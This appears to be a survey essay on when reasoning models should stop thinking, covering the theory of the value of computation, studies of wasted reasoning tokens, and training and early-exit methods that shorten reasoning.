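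The attention explanation needs a more careful test, because a fresh prompt removes the model's earlier doubts and false starts along with the extra text. Researchers could compare how well the model continues the same puzzle from the full trace, from a short statement of the current state, and from that statement preceded by irrelevant text as long as the trace. If length is the problem, the third continuation should do about as badly as the first. If it does as well as the second, the content of the earlier reasoning matters more than its length.

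## Do models misjudge the value of further computation?

Reasoning models often spend computation where it does little good, but not always because they misjudge the value of more thinking. When several questions share one reasoning budget, models mostly work through them in order, with little regard for how many points each is worth, so they may hardly be comparing benefits. On easy problems, they act as if using more tokens had nearly no downside. On questions with tempting distractors, the reasoning itself goes wrong, and a better sense of when to stop would limit the harm but not correct the reasoning.

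### What one more thought is worth

In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a series of decisions. An agent has to choose an action, but it also has to choose which computation to perform next and when to stop computing. Those choices about computation are metareasoning. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, restate Russell and Wefald's central quantity, the value of computation:

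value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computations

The improvement and the cost are both totals for the computation and any that follow it, assuming the agent continues optimally. An ideal agent performs the computation with the highest value and stops when no computation has a positive value.

A simpler version looks only one step ahead. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, writes it as:

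value of one more step = E[V(next state) − V(current state)] − κ

V is the expected worth of the best answer available in a given state, E is the expected value given what the agent knows now, and κ is the amount subtracted for taking the step. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and another block of thought subtracts 0.02.

| Problem | Chance of being right now | Chance after one more block | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Best choice |
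|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Stop |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 | +0.13 | Continue |

Difficulty affects whether the agent should continue only by changing the expected gain. On a harder problem, if another block would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.05 to 0.06, the agent should also stop, because the gain of 0.01 is less than the 0.02 penalty for the extra computation. If a correct answer to the easy problem were worth 10 instead of 1, the extra block would gain 0.10 and the agent should continue, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine whether they are wasted.

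An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. Suppose the first block on a problem only sets up an equation, which leaves the chance of being right at 0.40, and the second block solves it, which raises the chance to 0.70. The first block alone has a value of −0.02, so the agent stops, even though the two blocks together have a value of 0.30 − 0.04 = +0.26. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an emergency manager who runs simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make the manager confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more might.

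The one-step rule is optimal when each computation helps less than the one before. Callaway and colleagues compared the rule with a method that also considered the value of perfect information, using a task in which a program gathered noisy evidence and then made a yes-or-no prediction. Their method did 20% better on average when the best policy used more than one piece of evidence. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, by Russell and Wefald, had already shown that the one-step assumption fails in general. Even so, their program for the board game Othello relied on the assumption and soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions.

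### Free evidence never hurts an ideal agent

In this theory, an ideal agent regrets thinking only because thinking uses time or other resources. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers an ideal agent's expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, as had Hosiasson in a 1931 paper, according to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024).

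Suppose an agent must answer A or B and gives A a 60% chance of being right. If it answers now, it is right 60% of the time. If it first runs a free test that points to the right answer 80% of the time, and follows the result, it is right 80% of the time. If the test is right only 55% of the time, A remains more likely whatever the result, so the agent ignores the test and is still right 60% of the time.

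The proof generalizes this. Write g(k, j) for the probability of test result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

On the left, the agent picks the best act after seeing the result. On the right, it has to pick a single act before seeing the result. Seeing the result can't leave the agent worse off in expectation, because it could always ignore the result and pick the same act.

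Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends the theorem to an agent that only thinks and receives no new observation. The theorem still holds if the agent trusts its future beliefs. For example, if the agent supposes that thinking will lead it to give a claim a 70% chance, it must already give the claim a 70% chance under that supposition. Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions and gives an example of how each can fail. A reasoning model can break all three assumptions in this table.

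| Assumption | Skyrms's example of a failure | How a reasoning model can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence is free and leaves the options as they were | In a comedy film, Costello lights the only match to make sure it is dry | Tokens cost money and time, and whatever the model writes becomes part of its input |
| The agent updates its beliefs correctly | A prisoner expects a mindworm to make them believe the opposite of what they observe | The model treats irrelevant percentages as clues |
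| The agent then picks the best act | A compulsive loser updates correctly and picks the worst act | The model finds that "2" satisfies every condition and answers 26 |

The theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent uses. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by how good it would be to learn that it had done it, so it may turn down free information because choosing to look is itself bad news.

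Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem concerns the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. It doesn't guarantee that thinking helps on questions chosen to be misleading. The declines that Gema and colleagues found on such questions therefore don't show whether the models' habits are bad on average.

### When deeper search picks worse moves

Computer scientists found a similar problem decades before reasoning models. A program that plays a two-player game usually can't search to the end, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of games, looking further ahead makes the program's choice more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. This contradicted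 programmers' long-held belief that deeper search improves the choice. Zuckerman notes that Beal discovered the effect independently.

One of the simplest games in Nau's class shows how this happens. Whenever the choice matters, the player has one winning move and one losing move. Suppose that the program's estimate is wrong at 10% of positions, independently of one another, and that it breaks ties at random. Working the probabilities through gives:

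| Moves the program looks ahead | Chance of picking the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |

The program combines its estimates as if they were exact. A position looks safe only if every reply by the opponent leads to a position that looks safe, so a single wrong estimate can make the result wrong, and a deeper search combines more estimates. Eventually the good and bad moves tend to receive the same value, and the program's choice between them becomes arbitrary.

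Nau found no sign of this in chess or checkers, where deeper search had improved play. His proof assumes that errors at different positions are independent, but positions one move apart in a real game have a lot in common. Thirty years later, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found that looking ahead sometimes hurts in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order.

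A language model doesn't search a game tree, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to its reasoning. But the theorem does show that more computation can make decisions worse even when there is no penalty for using it. In the example above, a perfect stopping rule would stop the search after one move and be right 90% of the time. The program would still combine estimates in a faulty way, so it still couldn't benefit from a deeper search.

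### Four diagnoses

A model that reasons for too long might have any of four faults:

| Diagnosis | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model treats thought as nearly free | Extra reasoning is mostly harmless, and the least useful parts go first when tokens become scarce |
| The model overestimates what more thought will bring | It persists on questions it can't solve, even when tokens are scarce, and its forecasts of success are too high |
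| Nothing in the model estimates the value of more thought | Length follows habit and surface features, and hardly responds to what is at stake |
| The reasoning itself is biased | Accuracy falls with length even if tokens are free, and changes of mind lean in a predictable direction |

A model can have more than one of these faults, and the remedies differ. Penalizing token use would help a model that reasons as if extra tokens didn't matter. If a model has no estimate of the value of further computation, the penalty would shorten its reasoning but wouldn't make it better at choosing where to use its tokens.

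Several findings on easy problems are consistent with a model that gives almost no weight to the amount of computation it uses, which rewarding only the final answer would also teach. QwQ wrote thirteen solutions to "2 plus 3" and answered correctly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025), researchers made a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output less likely to write words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Responses to MATH500 problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little change in accuracy. The reduction was similar at every level of difficulty, though, so this kind of reflection may be a habit largely unrelated to the expected gain. Easy problems can't separate the two explanations, because they don't force the model to choose between further reasoning and anything else.

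### Exams with one budget for all the questions

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made models divide a single reasoning budget among all the questions on an exam, so tokens spent on one question were unavailable for the others. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each printed beside it. The models could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. The study tested seven models: two trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, three Qwen3 models, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

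The researchers measured how strongly the number of tokens a model used on a question correlated with the question's position in the exam, difficulty and point value. The table gives average rank correlations.

| Tokens compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

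Models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on later ones. In the exams with 20 questions, the five open models used no reasoning tokens on about half of the questions. Harder questions got more tokens, but the difference shrank as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that the models start on a hard question and keep going for as long as the budget allows, rather than deciding in advance to give it more tokens.

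On its own, this front-loading could come from a model that treats tokens as unlimited and then runs out. That makes it harder to explain what happened when the prompt told the open models to plan their budget wisely. They did substantial work on 54% of the questions in the longest exams, up from 40%, so they were evidently responding to the limit. But they still worked largely in the printed order, and the correlation between tokens and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They spread their effort more evenly without shifting it toward the questions worth more points. Reading the point values takes almost no computation, so this is good evidence that the models don't weigh the benefit of further work by default.

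When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly followed the printed order. They scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower on average than they did with the easy, valuable questions first. Fan and colleagues also tried giving each question a separate prompt and an equal share of the budget. With 20 questions, every model did better that way, by five points on average, though part of that gain may have come from removing any interference between questions. With five questions, the shared budget worked slightly better, so the models' own allocation isn't always worse than an equal split.

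The exams give weaker evidence that models overestimate the value of further reasoning. In one version with ten questions, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong when given the question alone and up to 40,960 tokens. The share ranged from 18% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 51% for the smallest model. A model that overestimates the value of further reasoning would spend tokens on such questions, but so would a model that takes the questions in order. One failed attempt also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a question, and that result wasn't available to the model when it started.

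### Useful signals that models don't act on

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that a model's internal signals can help decide when to stop reasoning, which is some evidence that the model estimates the value of further thought. In ordinary sampling, a model picks each token by its probability at that point. Huang and colleagues instead kept several versions of the reasoning trace going at once and favoured those with the highest average probability over all the tokens so far. On 100 MATH500 problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut its reasoning from 3,126 to 2,213 tokens.

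The marker that closes the trace tended to rank first among the candidates when it appeared in one of these versions. The probability of the next token alone was a much less reliable signal. A variant of the search that used only this probability, with the same settings, stopped after 1,712 tokens and got 79% right. The researchers conclude that models have an implicit signal for when to stop, and that ordinary sampling hides it.

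That reading is generous, because the ordinary runs used a high randomness setting and the search may have helped partly by avoiding unlikely tokens, whatever its effect on stopping. The search also has to write several candidate traces to find a short one. A high average probability means that the text is typical of what the model would write, not that another block of thought would add little. The current answers to two problems can each have a 40% chance of being right, while more work would raise one to 55% and leave the other unchanged. A stopping rule needs an estimate of that change, the gap between commitment and verdict in Zhou and colleagues' terms, and confidence in the current answer doesn't provide it.

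So the models probably have some of the information needed for an estimate, without combining it into one or acting on it. Oh and Gobet (2025) similarly argue in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that most reasoning systems start generating at once and check the result afterwards, without first judging how hard the task is and which strategy suits it. The paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tried adding such a step. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, the image model with the least wasted reasoning, about five surplus lines per trace, was one that its developers had trained to predict how difficult an input is.

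*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) tested agents, built on three frontier models, that explicitly decided at each point what work was worth doing before doing it. Across four benchmarks, they beat agents using the same model without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. They also used more of the available computation and kept improving at budgets where ordinary agents often levelled off, so the ordinary agents had been leaving useful work undone. Poor judgement about computation can make an agent think too little as well as too much, and a general tendency to overestimate the benefits of computation wouldn't explain thinking too little.

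A smaller result also shows a model using more tokens where reasoning helped less. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B played a game in which it first gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. With high reasoning effort, it used roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round on gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 on the conclusion. Yet reasoning reduced its losses by only 3.0 percentage points in the gathering phase, compared with 10.9 in the concluding phase. These are average gains over a whole phase, but the value of further computation depends on what the next tokens would add, so moving tokens from one phase to the other might not help.

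### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

Good's theorem applies to thinking only if the agent can trust the beliefs it will end up with. The beliefs of such an agent form a martingale, like the ideal forecasts in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, so their expected change is zero. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models meet this condition. They had a second model read each stage of the reasoning and rate how strongly it supported a claim, from 0 to 1. They then fitted a line to the results:

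change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

M is the Martingale Score, which is zero on average for an ideal reasoner. A positive score means the model tends to move further in the direction it already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, for example, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.9 gains 0.04 more in one step than one that starts at 0.5.

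They tested six models with three prompts on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions on whether to accept a scientific paper. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on opinions. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. On forecasts, where the researchers could check the outcomes, a stronger bias was associated with less accurate predictions.

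Errors in rating the starting belief can't easily explain this, because they would push M below zero. Writing style is a more serious alternative. A model may open with cautious sentences and finish with firm ones, as many essays do, so the ratings would rise even if the answer it would have given stayed the same. The study also provides little evidence about long reasoning traces, since DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the six models trained to reason at length. Its score was positive in all nine combinations.

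On the counting questions, Claude Opus 4 started with the right answer and gave it up, so entrenchment can't be the bias that hurt it. "Biased reasoning" therefore covers at least two separate faults: sticking too closely to an initial view, and giving too much weight to details that look meaningful. Stopping at a better time would help somewhat with both, but the model would still be unable to use longer reasoning on a question that needed it.

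Biased reasoning explains less of the problem in mathematics, since the small models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom lost a correct answer by continuing. Most of the problem there seems to be that models use computation on checks that don't change the answer.

### How people spend their effort

People also have to decide how long to think, so their solving times can be compared with the length of models' reasoning. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer. This held both within and across types of task. The published version covers seven tasks.

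Critics accept the correlation but dispute what it means. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, object that the argument assumes a causal link. By Wang's account of the debate, they found that raising the effort setting barely changed accuracy in five of six tasks. Another critic, Marin Dujmović, pointed out that similar behaviour doesn't establish a similar mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is a regularity worth explaining, and that trace length is linked to accuracy and to the complexity of the problem. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort levels on six tasks and found that the match with human times did not depend on the effort level.

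Such a match is only weak evidence that the extra effort was useful. Two agents can both take longer on hard problems, even if one persists when it is making progress and the other when it is lost. Wang separated these cases by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem, mainly on 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a coloured grid. The data included 4,091 human attempts.

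| Visual puzzles | People | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts compared with successful ones, all puzzles together | About 8% shorter | About 2.2 times as long |
| Successful attempts compared with failed ones at the same puzzle | About 27% longer | About 21% shorter |

On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had usually worked longer than those who failed, while successful models had usually written less. Across all puzzles, models' failed traces were much longer than their successful ones, but most of that gap disappears when comparing attempts at the same puzzle, because hard puzzles produce both long traces and failures. The remaining difference between people and models is statistically clear. Failed traces also contained more hesitant words such as "wait" than successful traces of the same length.

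Some people seem to have given up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter involved a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter 79. But these people may have been tired, bored or eager to finish, so giving up early doesn't prove good judgement. People and models could expect the same benefit from another minute of work and differ only in how much weight they give to the time and effort it takes. That would again suggest that models give little weight to the time and effort of thinking, not that they misjudge its benefits.

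The comparison has other limits:

- Each model attempted each puzzle once, so the study compares different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle suits one model and not another, the second model may write more and fail because the puzzle is harder for it.
- The models failed most of the puzzles. QwQ-32B solved 20 of 400, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of the 298 attempts that the study could score.
- The human data don't identify participants, so more persistent people may simply have been better at the puzzles.

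The pattern also varies by task. On short questions about physical and social situations, the estimates were in the same direction as on the visual puzzles, although the human difference was not statistically significant. On a test of relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed the two groups separately, but the estimate for models reversed direction when the groups were analysed together. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test, so it provides little evidence either way.

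### Measuring the return on more thought

A long failed trace may still have been a good bet when the model wrote it. If another 5,000 tokens solve a puzzle one time in five, four out of five such efforts will end in long failures, and all five may have been worth making. Wang proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would take the same model and problem, assign many runs at random to different token budgets, and ask for a final answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ended or reached its limit. They would then estimate:

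p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

Accuracy at budget b is the chance that a given model answers a given problem correctly when the researchers set the budget B to b. If accuracy rises with the budget, the long failures are a drawback of a policy that works. But the extra reasoning helps little if accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing.

Gema and colleagues' controlled setup comes close to this, but the models followed its prompts only loosely, and few of its tasks resemble ordinary work. Wang's version would measure the actual benefit of more reasoning on each problem, which most studies of overthinking don't do, but not the benefit the model expects. To find that out, researchers could pause some runs and ask the model how likely it is to be right if it stops now, and how likely if it gets another 5,000 tokens. Forecasts above the measured accuracy curve would show overestimation.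 Forecasts unrelated to the curve would suggest that the model has no usable estimate, or can't report the one it has. If the forecasts were accurate and the model still kept writing when they showed no gain, the fault would lie in how it weighs token use. If accuracy fell as the budget grew, that would point to a fault in the reasoning itself.

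## Can a model learn when to stop thinking?

Models can learn to stop sooner. In one of the best results, training cut a model's reasoning by almost half with hardly any loss of accuracy, at least in mathematics. Simply penalizing length tends to lower accuracy, and external rules that interrupt the reasoning are unreliable. Agents with a separate step for deciding what to do next give better answers but use more computation.

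These remedies also test the explanations for overthinking. If models overthink only because they have little reason to limit their tokens, penalizing tokens in training should remove the waste without affecting accuracy. But if models can't tell useful thought from useless thought, the penalty should remove some of both.

### Charging for thought during training

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a chain of reasoning z is:

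reward = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × (tokens in z)

The first term is the log-probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the chain, and the second is the same log-probability without the chain. The difference measures how much the chain helped. The penalty per token, γ, was 0.1. Both probabilities come from the model being trained, so the method needs an answer key but no separate judge.

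The model writes four chains for each question. The researchers keep the chains that score above the average for that question and train the original model on them. The new model then writes the next set of chains, and the cycle runs five times. In this invented example, the model has a 20% chance of giving the correct answer without reasoning:

| Chain | Tokens | Chance of correct answer | Gain in log-probability | Cost | Reward | Kept? |
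|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60% | 1.10 | 3.0 | −1.90 | Yes |
| B | 40 | 90% | 1.50 | 4.0 | −2.50 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 95% | 1.56 | 6.0 | −4.44 | No |
| D | 35 | 10% | −0.69 | 3.5 | −4.19 | No |

Chain C is the most accurate, but it uses 20 more tokens than B for a very small gain. Taken literally, the formula favours ten extra tokens only if they make the correct answer at least 2.7 times as likely.

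This reward measures the actual gain once the answer is known, whereas the value of computation is an expected gain. The trained model imitates chains whose gain turned out to justify their computation, so it may have learned to judge when reasoning is worthwhile, or only to be brief.

De Sabbata and colleagues trained two Llama models on 4,096 questions about school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared the results with those from STaR, an older method that runs a similar cycle but keeps every reasoning chain that leads to a correct answer. In the table, accuracy is a rescaled average over four test sets, and "easy" questions are those the original model could answer without reasoning.

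| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Tokens, hard questions | Tokens, easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | With token price | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With token price | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The token penalty cut reasoning by 23% and 32%. Accuracy showed no sign of falling, and its small gains could be due to chance. The smaller model became more selective, cutting 44% of its tokens on easy questions and 26% on hard ones. The larger model seems to have learned only to be brief, since it cut 31% on both.

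On a broader set of exam questions that neither model had trained on, the savings were 36% and 28%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the smaller model and fell by 3.8 for the larger one, but again neither change is clearly more than chance.

This is a weak test of the diagnosis because neither Llama model had learned to overthink. Their chains of thought were a couple of hundred tokens long, whereas reasoning models often produce thousands.

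### Rewarding progress within a trace

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, worked with small models that already reasoned at length. They divided each trace into blocks, starting a new block wherever the model wrote a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". They then measured how often the model would be right if it had to answer at the end of each block. This is the commitment in Zhou and colleagues' terms, and the progress of a block is the change in it:

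progress = P(correct if stopped after the block) − P(correct if stopped before the block)

A block of reasoning that raises the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 55% earns a bonus of 0.15. A redundant check earns nothing, and a block that leads the model away from a correct answer earns a negative bonus. The model receives this bonus on top of the usual reward for a correct final answer.

If the researchers added up the bonuses over a whole trace, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving only the difference between the final answer and an immediate guess, which the usual reward already covers. They therefore take partial traces from an earlier version of the model and score the next block by itself. Like any rule that looks only one step ahead, this gives no credit to a block that only prepares for the next one.

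The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepScaleR had already been through reinforcement learning.

| Training | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct answers, with a length penalty | 50.8% | Not tested |
| Correct answers, with a progress bonus | 55.9% | 47.1% |

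Qu and colleagues accurately describe the progress bonus as giving two to three times the gain of ordinary training, but the gains are small, at 1.4 points against 0.5 and 2.2 against 1.1. Responses were only slightly shorter than under ordinary training. They also report that when the model voted over several attempts, it needed 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, which mostly reflects better use of each token.

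The length penalty lowered DeepScaleR's score by 3.7 points on average and by 6.4 points on the 2025 AIME. A gentler penalty might have lowered it less. Still, if the model's only problem had been too little incentive to save tokens, it should have cut its least useful reasoning first, and this penalty evidently removed some useful reasoning as well.

### Training on a hidden stopping signal

The search that Huang and colleagues used to find short, accurate traces suggests that models carry some information about when to stop. One variant of the search scored candidates only by their next token, and stopped as soon as the marker that closes the trace appeared among eight candidates. When a further test required the marker to rank in the top four, the variant's accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, which beat ordinary sampling with about 30% fewer reasoning tokens. How strongly the model favours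 stopping is therefore useful information, though ordinary sampling can close a trace even when the marker is an unlikely choice.

Searching over several candidate traces for every question takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues used the search in training instead. Their models ordinarily sampled eight responses to each question during reinforcement learning, and the new version replaced two of these with responses found by search. This increased the smallest model's training time from 27.1 to 30.2 hours, but the finished models needed no search. The table averages their results over MATH500, two years of the AIME and OlympiadBench.

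| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With two searched responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.7%, 9,451 tokens | 42.6%, 6,815 tokens | 44.3%, 5,672 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1%, 8,889 tokens | 56.0%, 6,816 tokens | 57.0%, 4,895 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4%, 12,902 tokens | 69.5%, 9,134 tokens | 70.1%, 7,004 tokens |

Qwen3-8B, the strongest of these models, used 46% fewer tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, as we would expect if most of the extra reasoning had been waste. The smallest model gained 3.6 points, about half of which came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

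Huang and colleagues also compared their method with four others that shorten reasoning. On MATH500, the other four shortened the smallest model's responses by 39–48% but lowered its score by 1.2 to 2.8 points. Their method, which uses searched responses, shortened them by 40% and raised the score by 1.6 points. How the training selects short traces therefore seems to matter as much as the amount of shortening.

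The models may have copied a more direct style instead of learning to use an internal stopping signal. The search supplies short responses that are often correct, and Chen and colleagues had already saved many tokens by training a model on its own shorter answers.

### Rules that interrupt the trace

An early-exit rule ends a model's reasoning from outside, without changing the model. Typically, a program pauses the reasoning trace, prompts the model for a provisional answer and decides whether to let it continue. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) describes two common designs. DEER prompts for an answer when the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model is confident enough in it. DynaSoR prompts at fixed intervals and stops when successive answers agree. As the paper's title suggests, a model may keep reasoning in its visible answer after the program has closed the trace with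 the &lt;/think&gt; marker, so a fair measure of savings has to include the whole response.

Agreement is a weaker signal than it seems. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that the program forces the model to answer even when it has not settled on an answer. A model halfway through a calculation may repeat a placeholder several times before correcting it. The study found that stopping on agreement mostly removed the computation that would have corrected the answer. This is consistent with *Thinking Past the Answer*, where accuracy fell when researchers stopped traces after five unchanged answers.

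Other methods learn from complete reasoning traces, which show whether an answer later changed. *Settle* (2026) trains the model to end its trace once its answer has settled, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that learned this perfectly would use fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) instead trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to detect when the model has settled on an answer. The setting that stopped reasoning earliest saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the model's full accuracy, so a score of 70% would drop to about 62%. A setting that stopped later saved 26% of tokens and kept 98% of full accuracy.

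*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is a survey that also tested existing methods on five models and three kinds of task. No method was best in every case. DEER and two others offered reasonable trade-offs on several models. More aggressive methods often lost a lot of accuracy, and in one comparison TERMINATOR scored 28.6%, compared with 74.9% for full reasoning.

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues estimated how much each type of control could save if it always made the best choice. Their six models averaged 72.3% with full reasoning.

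| What the controller chooses | When it chooses | Share of the full token budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to reason at all | Before reasoning, for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
| A token limit | Before reasoning, for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| A stopping point | During each trace | 14.2% | About 81% |

The more closely a method can follow an individual trace, the more it could save. But these limits come from the study's oracle, so the 14.2% depends partly on hindsight, as do the study's estimates of lost accuracy. The oracle can also save tokens by spending none on questions the model never solves.

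Guan and colleagues then tested one practical method of each type, and all three fell short of the corresponding limit. ThinkSwitcher, which decides whether to reason, comes closest to estimating the value of computation because it predicts accuracy with and without reasoning and compares the two. ThinkBrake, the early-exit method, stops reasoning when the closing marker is nearly as probable as the best alternative token. This reflects the model's readiness to stop but doesn't estimate what further reasoning would add. The token counts leave out the computation needed to run these methods.

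A complicated stopping rule may not be justified even if it saves tokens compared with full reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) notes that most evaluations leave out the simplest alternative, which is to give every question the same token budget. If a model writes 8,000 tokens on average and a uniform limit of 5,000 would do almost as well, a rule that saves 35% achieves little more than that limit would. Guan and colleagues don't make this comparison either, because their limits vary from question to question.

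### A separate controller for agents

An agent has more to decide than when to stop. Suppose it has a proof with one doubtful step. It could check that step, repair it, or start again with another approach. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, a controller makes these choices and assigns the work to other model calls, known as workers. Each cycle has four stages:

1. Assess the new results and update a short account of progress.
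2. Propose what to do next, without being told the remaining budget, so that expensive but promising options aren't ruled out early.
3. Evaluate which proposal is worth its cost, given the budget that remains.
4. Dispatch the chosen work, together with the earlier results each worker needs.

The third stage is a rough version of metareasoning. The controller is an ordinary language model following written instructions, with no special training or numerical estimate of value. Its calls count toward the same budget as the workers' calls. The comparison agent uses the same workers but chooses each action in a single call, with its whole history as input.

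The controller raised scores by about four points on average, with gains ranging from 0.4 to 9.2 points across three models and four benchmarks. The limit was 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 for a programming test in which agents rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. On that test, GPT-5.5's score rose from 63.7% to 71.5%.

The ordinary GPT-5.5 agent stopped after using about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while agents with the controller used roughly 89% to 101%, so these gains didn't come from saving computation. (A run could slightly exceed its limit by finishing work it had already started.) But more calls alone were not enough. The ordinary Claude Opus 4.8 agent roughly doubled its calls as its budget grew from 400 to 1,200, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%. With the controller, Opus 4.8 scored 67.2% with a budget of 1,200 calls but only 56.6% with 400, probably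 because deciding what to do used up too much of the smaller budget.

The controller could also judge work more accurately than the worker that produced it. On competition proofs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, close to chance, compared with 88% for the controller's verdict. The gap was smaller for the other two models, but the result suggests that early-exit rules may be unreliable when they depend on a model's confidence in what it has just written.

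The experiment changed several things at once, including the stages, the shorter history and the access to stored results, so it can't show which of them helped. The controller could also overthink. On chess problems it did worse than the ordinary agent, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that needless rechecking had overturned correct answers.

### What better stopping leaves unsolved

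When a model works through a single trace, these methods mostly save tokens. The more successful training methods cut reasoning by about a quarter to a half, while average accuracy rarely rose by more than three or four points. Zhou and colleagues' perfect stopping rule would have added only about two points on MATH500, so a larger gain would probably require better reasoning rather than a better stopping point. For the agents, nearly all the benefit was better answers, and they used more computation to produce them.

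If the reasoning itself is biased, stopping earlier can at best recover the answer the model would have given with less thought. De Sabbata and colleagues' results on common-sense questions may be an example. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4% when it answered directly and 60.4% when prompted to reason. After training with a penalty for using more tokens, it scored 67.2%, about the same as when it answered directly.

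On the game-counting question, Claude Opus 4's trace reached the correct answer, 2, but ended at 26. A confidence rule might have stopped it at 2, but could equally have stopped it at 26. Training like that in *Settle* uses the model's own final answer as the target, so here it would teach the model to reach 26 sooner. A penalty for each token would favour answering at once, which would give the right answer here but wouldn't help with a question that contains the same kind of distraction and also needs long reasoning.

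Progress rewards come closest to correcting the reasoning, because they penalize the passage in which the model abandons 2. They could teach a model to ignore irrelevant percentages if it trained on enough questions of this kind, but Qu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, where such distractions are rare. The method also requires a known correct answer, so it doesn't apply directly to questions such as whether a model minds being switched off.

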